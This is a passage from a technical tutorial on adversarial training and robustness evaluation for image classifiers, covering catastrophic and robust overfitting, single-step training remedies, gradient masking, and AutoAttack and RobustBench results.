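The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples misclassified every PGD example, yet it was more accurate on FGSM examples (95.1%) than on clean images (90.3%). A narrower network showed the same pattern, with accuracies of 90.9% on FGSM examples, 87.4% on clean images and 0.0% on PGD examples. The training loss did not reveal the failure, since the wide network's loss on its FGSM examples was 0.0056, close to the 0.0037 that ordinary training reached on clean images.

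FGSM can make images easier to classify because it computes the perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. In the two-pixel classifier, FGSM shifts every image of the first class by (−ε, +ε) and every image of the other class by (+ε, −ε). A network could learn to recognise those two shifts and classify images from them alone, which is called label leaking.

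Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who described label leaking in 2016, advised making single-step examples without the true label. That removes the leak, but the attack is still weak. Training on PGD examples deals with both problems but takes much more computation.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Results like these convinced many researchers that single-step training could not produce robust models. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that it could if the attack started from a random point. They drew each pixel's initial change uniformly between −ε and +ε, took one signed step and clipped the total change to the same range. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, under a PGD test with 50 steps and ten restarts.

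| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The best of these runs took 12 minutes on one graphics card. PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.69%, so the claim that single-step training is "as effective" is too strong for CIFAR-10. The two methods were much closer on MNIST. Exact verification of small networks, which doesn't depend on any attack, found that 96.8% of images were robust at ε = 0.1 after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

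The two runs that ended at 0.00% had been reasonably robust earlier, but lost their robustness within a couple of epochs. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting, and suspect that it also explains why earlier attempts at FGSM training failed.

Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to a lack of variety in the training examples. Without a random start, FGSM changes every pixel by exactly −ε or +ε, except those with a zero gradient. A step of 16/255 from a random start has the same effect because it moves every pixel to one end of its interval. With a step of 10/255, about 37.5% of pixels stop short of the end, so the training examples also include intermediate changes. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbed pixels tended to lie between their original values and the limits, a range that the training examples had not covered.

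*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model responds to a hidden trigger pattern. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse more finely by saving the weights of an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero, so FGSM no longer pointed towards the errors that PGD could find. Pan then interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights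 to the collapsed weights. Along this line, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Minimising the training loss would therefore do almost nothing to reverse the collapse.

A drop in the cosine gives a short warning of collapse. In runs recorded every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. An epoch in these runs has about 383 batches, so a log with one entry per epoch can miss the decline entirely.

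Another early sign is that some attacked images have a lower loss than the originals. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls these abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse. Counting them requires only one extra forward pass on the clean images.

To detect the collapse, Wong and colleagues ran PGD-5 on a single training batch at the end of each epoch. By stopping when accuracy suddenly dropped, they kept a model with 38.86% robust accuracy from the run with no random start and one with 40.38% from the run with a step of 16/255. A weaker attack can miss the collapse. In Pan's runs, accuracy against an attack of three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% after the collapse, so ten steps are a safer minimum.

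### Making single-step training reliable

The simplest remedy after a collapse is to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with PGD, or with a smaller step and a random start. *SORA* (2026) groups most other remedies into randomised attacks, penalties added to the loss, and step sizes that adapt during training. N-FGSM, one of the randomised methods, draws its starting noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result.

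GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced in 2020, is a penalty. It adds this term to the loss:

λ · [1 − cos(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y))]

Here η is a random perturbation within the budget, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero when both pixel gradients point the same way. They always do in the two-pixel classifier, where a single step finds the highest loss. GradAlign pushes a deep network towards this alignment. GradAlign is slow because the penalty contains gradients, and the parameter update has to differentiate through them.

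"Free" training, from Shafahi and colleagues in 2019, gets its attack steps from backward passes that training needs anyway.

1. Batch: take a batch of images and add the perturbation left over from the previous batch.
2. Gradients: run one backward pass to compute both the pixel and the parameter gradients.
3. Updates: move the perturbation by a signed step of size ε, clip it to the budget, and update the parameters.
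4. Replay: repeat lines 2 and 3 on the same batch, m times in all.

Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total computation close to that of ordinary training, but each perturbation is one parameter update out of date, and the first one on every batch was made for different images. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) measured 46.13% robust accuracy for a wide CIFAR-10 network trained this way with m = 8. But when Wong and colleagues gave every method a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, free training and PGD-7 both took about 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while single-step training took 6.3 minutes. On ImageNet, free training took 52 hours and single-step training took 12, and they reached similar robustness.

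In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than 20 methods with the same network and 100-epoch schedule. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, along with the method from Pan's later paper. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 69.2% | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 0.55 h |
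| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 0.53 h |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3 ± 0.2% | 0.55 h |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 0.54 h |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 1.56 h |
| LIET (2025) | 80.7% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 0.72 h |
| Pan's method (2026) | 79.7% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 1.05 h |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 1.95 h |

The large spread in results for random-start FGSM shows that a random start alone isn't dependable over a long run. GradAlign is far more consistent but takes 80% as long as PGD. N-FGSM does almost as well in a third of GradAlign's time, so it is the better first choice. LIET is designed to remove label information during training, much as Kurakin and colleagues advised, and comes within half a point of PGD with weight averaging.

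Results on one dataset don't always carry over to another. A method that penalises abnormal adversarial examples scored 47.4% on CIFAR-10 but averaged only 8.7% on a 200-class set of small ImageNet pictures. The standard deviation on the second set was 11.7 points, so some runs had probably collapsed.

Pan's method uses the running average of the weights as a backup, because the average's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44% to 46% while the current weights collapsed. When PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with the average. This threshold separates healthy runs, which never dipped by more than 6.5 points, from collapses, which all began with a dip of at least 9.6. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch too late and ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

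The reset works only if the average stays robust. With plain FGSM training it gave 38.3%, because the average eventually deteriorated too. Pan therefore combines it with penalties that keep the logits of clean and attacked images close together. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them.

In one collapsed run, PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images stayed at 59%, so this check did not detect the collapse. Clean accuracy, however, had climbed to about 92.5%, compared with about 80% in healthy runs. A sudden jump in clean accuracy is therefore a reason to run a stronger attack, even if PGD-10 accuracy looks normal.

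On CIFAR-100, Pan's method scored 27.15% and PGD with weight averaging scored 26.90%. That lead is too small to be strong evidence that Pan's method is better, since Pan tuned the penalties separately for each dataset and also worked on LIET and the benchmark. Good single-step methods do now come close to PGD in a third to a half of the training time.

### Robust overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting removes nearly all robustness at once, while robust overfitting is slower and affects PGD training too. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on held-out ones, usually soon after the learning rate first drops.

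Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found overfitting on every dataset they tried. The table gives robust test accuracy with L-infinity budgets. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
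| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

With L2 budgets, the fall ranged from 1.2 points on SVHN to 31.8 on ImageNet. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't prevent it, and their best accuracy was lower than that of a schedule with one sharp drop in the learning rate.

Mądry and colleagues' training losses on CIFAR-10 may reflect the same problem. On PGD examples, the training loss was 1.11 for their narrow network and 0.022 for the wide one. The wide network had learned the attacked training images almost perfectly, but its robust test accuracy was only 2.1 points higher, so little of what it learned carried over to new images.

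Nobody has settled the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* again attributes the failure to the loss of features that classes share, but describes the loss as gradual. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that a large enough network can fit its attacked training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones, if the classes are well separated and the data meet certain other conditions. Their proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that ordinary training would find them.

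### Early stopping and later remedies

The standard remedy is to save a checkpoint after every epoch and keep the one with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this. The checkpoint they chose without using the test set had 53.1% robust test accuracy, close to the 53.3% of the best checkpoint in the run.

Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over ordinary PGD training. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, using the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint of ordinary PGD training in the same way, with the same kind of network and the same 20-step attack, and it reached 57.7%. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%.

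Common ways of reducing overfitting did worse than early stopping on its own:

| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| Tuned weight decay | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout (blanking out a random square) | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 50.9% | 53.7% |

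Combining these with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points. Only additional unlabelled images gave a clear improvement. A smaller network doesn't help either, because wider networks were more robust at both their best and final checkpoints, although the gap between those checkpoints remained.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, attacks the weights as well as the images. Its objective is

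min over θ of max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max{L(θ + v, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε}

where v is a small change to the weights. In each update, AWP first attacks the images as usual. It then shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on those images, limiting each layer's shift to a small fraction of the layer's size, such as 0.5%. It computes the parameter gradient there, undoes the shift and applies that gradient to the original weights. This adds about one forward-backward pass to the 11 that PGD-10 training already needs.

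Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are shifted slightly. Suppose two settings of the weights both have a training loss of 0.2, but a small shift can raise the loss to 0.25 for the first and 0.9 for the second. Ordinary adversarial training does not distinguish between them, while AWP favours the first. The reasoning is that such weights depend less on details of the training set, so they should do better on new images.

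Weight averaging is easier to add. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training scored 50.5% under AutoAttack with averaging and 44.3% without it, although clean accuracy was 3 points lower with averaging. Both runs used the checkpoint that did best on held-out data. If averaging was the only difference between them, it added about six points on top of early stopping. Averaging also accounts for some of the benchmark's more striking claims, because many of its single-step methods beat PGD without averaging but none beat PGD with it on CIFAR-10.

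Later augmentation methods may also do better than cutout and mixup. Asante and colleagues point to IDBH (2023), which combines flips, shifted crops, changes of shape and random erasing while controlling how hard the resulting images are. AROID (2024) chooses the changes separately for each image.

### Too little capacity

A network can also be too small to learn anything from PGD examples. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST at ε = 0.3. They started with a network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and 64 units in the layer after that, then repeatedly doubled these numbers. The small networks learned to classify digits when trained on unaltered images, but when trained on PGD examples they assigned every image to the same class.

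With ten equally common classes, this failure gives about 10% accuracy on both clean and attacked examples. The loss usually stays near log 10, about 2.30, which is the loss from assigning every class the same probability.

A constant answer can be a good solution when the attack is strong, because no perturbation can change it. If all the weights in the two-pixel classifier are zero, both classes get a probability of 0.5 and the loss is 0.693, whatever the attacker does. On the attacked image, the usual weights give a higher loss than this at ε = 0.1 (0.744) but a lower one at ε = 0.05 (0.621).

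A warm-up schedule makes use of this by starting with a small budget:

εₜ = ε · min(1, t/T)

where t is the current epoch and T is the length of the warm-up. With ε = 8/255 and T = 5, the budget is 1.6/255 in the first epoch and rises by the same amount each epoch until it reaches 8/255. The network can then learn the classes before the attack reaches full strength, as it did in Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs at 24/255.

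Held-out accuracy should be measured at the full attack budget throughout training. If the test budget grows with the training budget, accuracy may fall only because the attack is getting stronger. This fall looks like robust overfitting and could cause early stopping to select a model from the warm-up.

If a warm-up doesn't help, the next step is to train the same network on clean images. If that fails too, the fault is probably in the code or the learning rate. If it succeeds, the network needs more filters per layer or a smaller final budget.

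### Matching symptoms to causes

| Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy | PGD-10, training images | PGD-10, held-out images | Likely cause | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, or suddenly higher | Close to clean accuracy or above it | Near zero | Near zero | Label leaking or catastrophic overfitting | Return to an earlier checkpoint; use PGD, or a random start with a smaller step |
| Suddenly higher | High | High | High | A collapse that PGD-10 misses | Attack with more steps and a different loss |
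| Steady or rising | Rising on training images, falling on held-out ones | Rising | Falling over many epochs | Robust overfitting | Keep the best held-out checkpoint; add weight averaging or AWP |
| At chance | At chance | At chance | At chance | Too little capacity, or too large a budget at the start | Warm up the budget, then widen the network |
| Moderate | Moderate | Low and no longer rising | Almost as low | Too little capacity to fit the attacked images | Widen the network |

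## Testing whether the robustness is real

A model can pass every check during training and still be easy to fool, because PGD-10 finds only some of the errors within the perturbation budget. Testing the finished model requires stronger and more varied attacks than those used in training.

### An upper bound on robust accuracy

If an attack fools the model on an image, that image is not robust. If the attack fails, either no permitted change fools the model or the attack missed one that does. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that some share of the images is robust, but this bound is often far too low unless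 the network was trained for such proofs.

Occasionally the two bounds nearly meet. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network whose designers had proved that at least 93.32% of test images were robust. Under AutoAttack, the network still classified 93.96% correctly, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. Most networks have no useful lower bound, so only stronger attacks can bring the estimate closer to their true robustness.

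Running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them gives a tighter bound on robust accuracy than the best attack alone. On one CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests, the two strongest of four attacks left accuracies of 33.61% and 31.19%, but only 29.35% of images survived all four.

The attack used in training is a weak test of robustness because training has already removed many of the errors it finds. Carlini and colleagues warn that even the strongest known attack may no longer be the strongest against a model trained to resist it. Testing with a near copy of the training attack adds little. For example, the basic iterative method is just PGD without the random start.

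### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because the gradients mislead the attack. It can be an accident of training, as with FGSM training at large budgets, or a consequence of the defence's design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the second kind obfuscated gradients. They describe three forms and a way around each:

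- Shattered gradients: the defence contains an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding, or one that causes numerical errors. The attacker runs the defence normally on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
- Stochastic gradients: the defence makes random changes at test time, so one gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation.
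- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence processes the image through many rounds of computation before classifying it, and backpropagation through all of them fails. The attacker optimises a different variable that produces images the defence leaves unchanged, or uses BPDA.

Suppose someone defends the two-pixel classifier by rounding each pixel to one decimal place. The image (0.6, 0.4) keeps its margin of 0.4. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD started from the original image never moves, and the model looks robust at any budget. BPDA computes the gradient as if rounding left the pixels unchanged, which restores the gradient signs (−1, +1). Two steps of 0.03 then reach (0.54, 0.46), which rounds to (0.5, 0.5) and is misclassified. The smallest L-infinity change that causes a misclassification has fallen from 0.08 to just over 0.05, so rounding has made this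 image easier to attack.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine methods from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven of the methods relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, at the budgets the original papers had chosen.

| Method | Form of obfuscation | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
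| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | Shattered | 0% |
| Detector based on distances between neighbouring inputs | Shattered | 5% |
| Random removal of network units | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

The count of six is slightly high because it includes the detector, which its designers had not proposed as a defence and which Athalye and colleagues did not attack directly. They showed only that it missed high-confidence adversarial examples made against the original classifier.

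Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. Its designers built a version of PGD for these lists, trained against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. BPDA lowered that to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for Mądry and colleagues' PGD training without the encoding. A result in the original paper already gave reason to doubt the 80% figure. Examples transferred from another network had lowered accuracy to 67%, so an attack without access to the model's gradients had done better than one with access.

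An attack that averaged over the resizing defence's random patterns cut accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though the attack counted as successful only if the model misclassified the image all ten times. The defence's designers had said that an attack covering many more random patterns would be computationally impossible.

The two methods without obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either method below the level originally claimed for it.

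### A test procedure

The evaluator should fix the norm and the budget before testing, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A thousand test images are enough for most of the checks, though the sampling error at 50% accuracy is about three percentage points either way.

1. Large budget: run PGD at increasing budgets. Accuracy should keep falling and reach zero when the distance is unlimited. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, it should be no better than chance.
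2. More steps: double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
3. One step against many: compare PGD with FGSM. PGD should fool the model on more images.
4. Loss: replace cross-entropy with the margin loss, then target each wrong class in turn.
5. Restarts: use at least ten random starts per image.
6. Transfer: make examples on similar models and feed them to the tested one.
7. Gradient-free attacks: run one attack that uses the class scores and another that sees only the predicted label.
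8. Defence-specific attack: work out why the defence might stop the earlier attacks, and build one that gets around the obstacle.
9. Result: report the share of images that survive everything, together with the clean accuracy and all the attack settings.

The first three checks test the attack more than the model. If FGSM beats PGD, or a larger perturbation budget doesn't cause more errors, the attack is faulty and the accuracy measured with it isn't evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but they mention a defence that took a million steps to attack. They see little reason to assume that an attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

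Targeted and untargeted attacks can find different errors because an untargeted attack mostly lowers the correct class's score, while a targeted one raises the score of another class.

Transfer attacks work best when the source network is as close as possible to the tested one, such as the same design without the defence. A PGD-trained network is also worth trying, and examples that fool several source networks at once are more likely to transfer. Carlini-Wagner examples need a high κ to transfer well.

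Gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries per image. Random sampling is cruder but very easy to run, and Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand samples on each of about a hundred images. These attacks use less information than PGD, so they should do worse on each image as well as on average. Any image on which only they succeed deserves a closer look. In the rounded two-pixel classifier, one point in 16 within a budget of 0.1 is an error, so random sampling would reveal the masking almost immediately. Examples made on the original classifier at (0.5, 0.5) would also transfer to the rounded one. Randomised models often defeat gradient-free attacks.

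Designing an attack for a specific defence takes the most thought. Testers can start by removing parts of the defence one at a time. If the attack still fails after they remove the part that supposedly protects the model, the attack is probably broken. With a randomised defence, they can fix the random draw, get the attack working, and then restore the randomness. A new attack should also be tested on a model known to be vulnerable, because its failure against a defence is not evidence of robustness if it fails against every model.

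Carlini and colleagues stress that a checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow the advice could still overstate the robustness of their defenses, and wanted a test that needed no tuning.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is that test. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, each on the images that survived the ones before.

| Attack | What it looks for | Effort per image |
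|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Highest loss within the budget | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss | An error in a chosen class | 9 classes, 100 steps each |
| FAB, targeted | Smallest change that causes an error | 9 classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | An error, by random search | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD adjusts its step size automatically, starting at 2ε and halving it when progress is poor, by the rule described under PGD convergence. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The checks get closer together as the attack moves from exploring to refining the best image so far. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first check comes at step 220, so the attack explores for longer before settling.

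Each move also keeps some momentum. If z is the image after an ordinary PGD step and projection, the next image is

xᵗ⁺¹ = P(xᵗ + 0.75 (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹))

where P projects back into the budget and the valid pixel range.

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is Carlini and Wagner's margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

DLR = −(z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y}) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

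Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first, the margin loss is −2 and the DLR loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 changes the margin loss to −2,000 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. Defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks by enlarging the logits, but that doesn't weaken an attack that uses the DLR loss. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so it doesn't apply to the two-pixel classifier.

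The targeted version replaces the strongest wrong class with a chosen class t and changes the denominator:

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Croce and Hein measured what each change contributes by averaging robust accuracy over 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
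| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

The step-size rule lowers accuracy by one or two points, less than changing the loss does. The DLR loss does little better than the margin loss on average, so the stronger argument for it is consistency. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better. Targeting lowered accuracy further on some models, from 48.41% to 35.93% on one CIFAR-10 defence.

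FAB, introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. It treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat near the current image, and uses this to move towards a nearby misclassified image. The images it finds lie on or very near the boundary, so slight randomness in the model can undo the misclassification. Croce and Hein therefore don't use FAB on randomised defences.

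*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradients, so masked gradients have no effect on it. The attack changes a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. The perturbation stays near the maximum allowed size throughout.

### Published defences under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original test had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

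The table shows robust accuracy for five CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 or the nearly equal 0.031. Mądry and colleagues trained the first, and the others come from papers by Zhang and Xu (2020), Wang and Zhang (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

| Model | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
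| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

On the Mądry network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point, and the gradient-free attack does worse than all of them, as expected. On the Xiao network, the gradient-free attack is the strongest by 12 points and FAB does not fool the model on any image. These results are a clear sign of gradient masking. The claimed robustness of the Zhang and Xu model and the Wang and Zhang model was about 20 points higher than that of the Mądry network, but both turned out to be less robust than it.

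No single attack is safe to use alone. In their worst cases, cross-entropy left accuracy 89 points higher than the best attack did, Square Attack left it 70 points higher, and FAB left it 59 points higher. Targeted DLR never left it more than 12 points higher, but on MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four on all nine networks.

Croce and Hein also re-tested nine results for randomised defences. AutoAttack lowered all nine, seven by more than 10 points. In these tests, Auto-PGD averaged 20 gradients at every step. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but don't claim that it finds every error.

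### What RobustBench standardises

Even with a good attack, results from different papers are hard to compare if the budgets or test images differ. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that fixes these choices. It uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an L-infinity budget of 4/255 on ImageNet. Its organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the figures in a paper, and they mark models trained on extra data.

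The leaderboard has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved against each model. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the organisers then run further attacks and invite others to do the same. For the three highest CIFAR-10 entries in the 2021 L-infinity table, a further targeted attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 points. AutoAttack seems to miss few errors in models trained with ordinary adversarial training, at least among errors that similar attacks can find.

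RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that behave randomly at test time, and models that run an optimisation loop before classifying. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that such features often hinder the attack without making the model more robust. The leaderboard therefore does not measure the robustness of such defences, and each one needs an attack designed for it.

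### PGD-100 against AutoAttack on ImageNet

The gap between a long PGD run and AutoAttack is smaller on adversarially trained models without obvious masking, but it still matters. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists both results for 17 ImageNet models from RobustBench, all tested on the same 1,000 images at ε = 4/255. The table shows results for six of the models, named by first author and year.

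| Model | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti 2022, XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% | 2.9 |
| Chen 2024, WRN-50-2 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.4% | 6.0 |
| Singh 2023, ConvNeXt-T | 73.4% | 55.1% | 50.1% | 5.0 |
| Rodriguez-Munoz 2024, Swin-B | 79.1% | 55.6% | 53.1% | 2.5 |
| Singh 2023, ConvNeXt-L | 78.1% | 61.6% | 60.5% | 1.1 |
| Xu 2024, Swin-L | 79.0% | 64.4% | 61.4% | 3.0 |

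PGD-100 overstated robust accuracy on all 17 models, by three points on average. On at least 60 of the 1,000 images, the Chen model withstood 100 steps of PGD but not AutoAttack. The two attacks rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.994, so PGD-100 is good enough for a rough ordering of models like these, but it is less reliable for close comparisons. The Chen model leads XCiT-S12 by 2.4 points under PGD-100 but trails it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack. A two-point improvement measured only with PGD is therefore weak evidence that a model is more robust.

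### Accuracy at every budget

AutoAttack measures accuracy at one budget, while the distances from the full Carlini-Wagner attack give a curve of accuracy against budget. Suppose the L2 distances for ten images are 0, 0.04, 0.09, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55 and 0.80, where zero means the model gets the original image wrong.

| L2 budget | Images still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
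| 0.10 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 2 | 20% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0% |

PGD would need a separate run for each row. Every point on the curve is still an upper bound.

A curve helps compare models because two models can score the same at 0.5 but differ widely at 0.25 or 1. Carlini and colleagues recommend using the mean or median distance instead of the success rate when a single number must summarize an unlimited attack.

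### Distances against proven minima

For very small networks, researchers can check how far the attack's distances are from the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or returns one. They started from the Carlini-Wagner distance and used binary search to find the distance to the nearest adversarial example to within 0.001.

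Their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy. They took ten images and targeted each of the nine wrong classes, for 90 cases, then repeated the experiment on a copy trained with PGD. Under L-infinity distance, Reluplex finished 38 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the PGD-trained one. It finished 35 cases on both networks, and the table gives the mean distances for those.

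| Network | Carlini-Wagner | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| PGD-trained | 0.18 | 0.165 |

The true minimum distance was, on average, about 12% smaller than the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack on the ordinary network and 11% smaller on the other network, with the difference calculated for each case before averaging. An accuracy curve built from the attack's distances would be slightly too optimistic, but not badly wrong. In many cases, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% closer than the attack's result, because the attack had started in the wrong direction and settled in a poorer local minimum. Random restarts did not help much, but a small first step towards the true minimum did.

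PGD training raised the mean proven minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. (The paper reports a 423% improvement, but the increase is about 323%.) This result doesn't depend on any attack, so no future attack can overturn it, and it rules out masking as the explanation on this network. However, the PGD-trained copy was easier to fool in seven of the 35 cases, where the minimum was 12.8% smaller on average.

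The evidence covers ten images on a tiny network, and only the cases Reluplex could finish. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) later found exact minima on MNIST two to three orders of magnitude faster. It also showed that certified lower bounds that take less compute are well below the true minimum, and that the gap widens in deeper networks.

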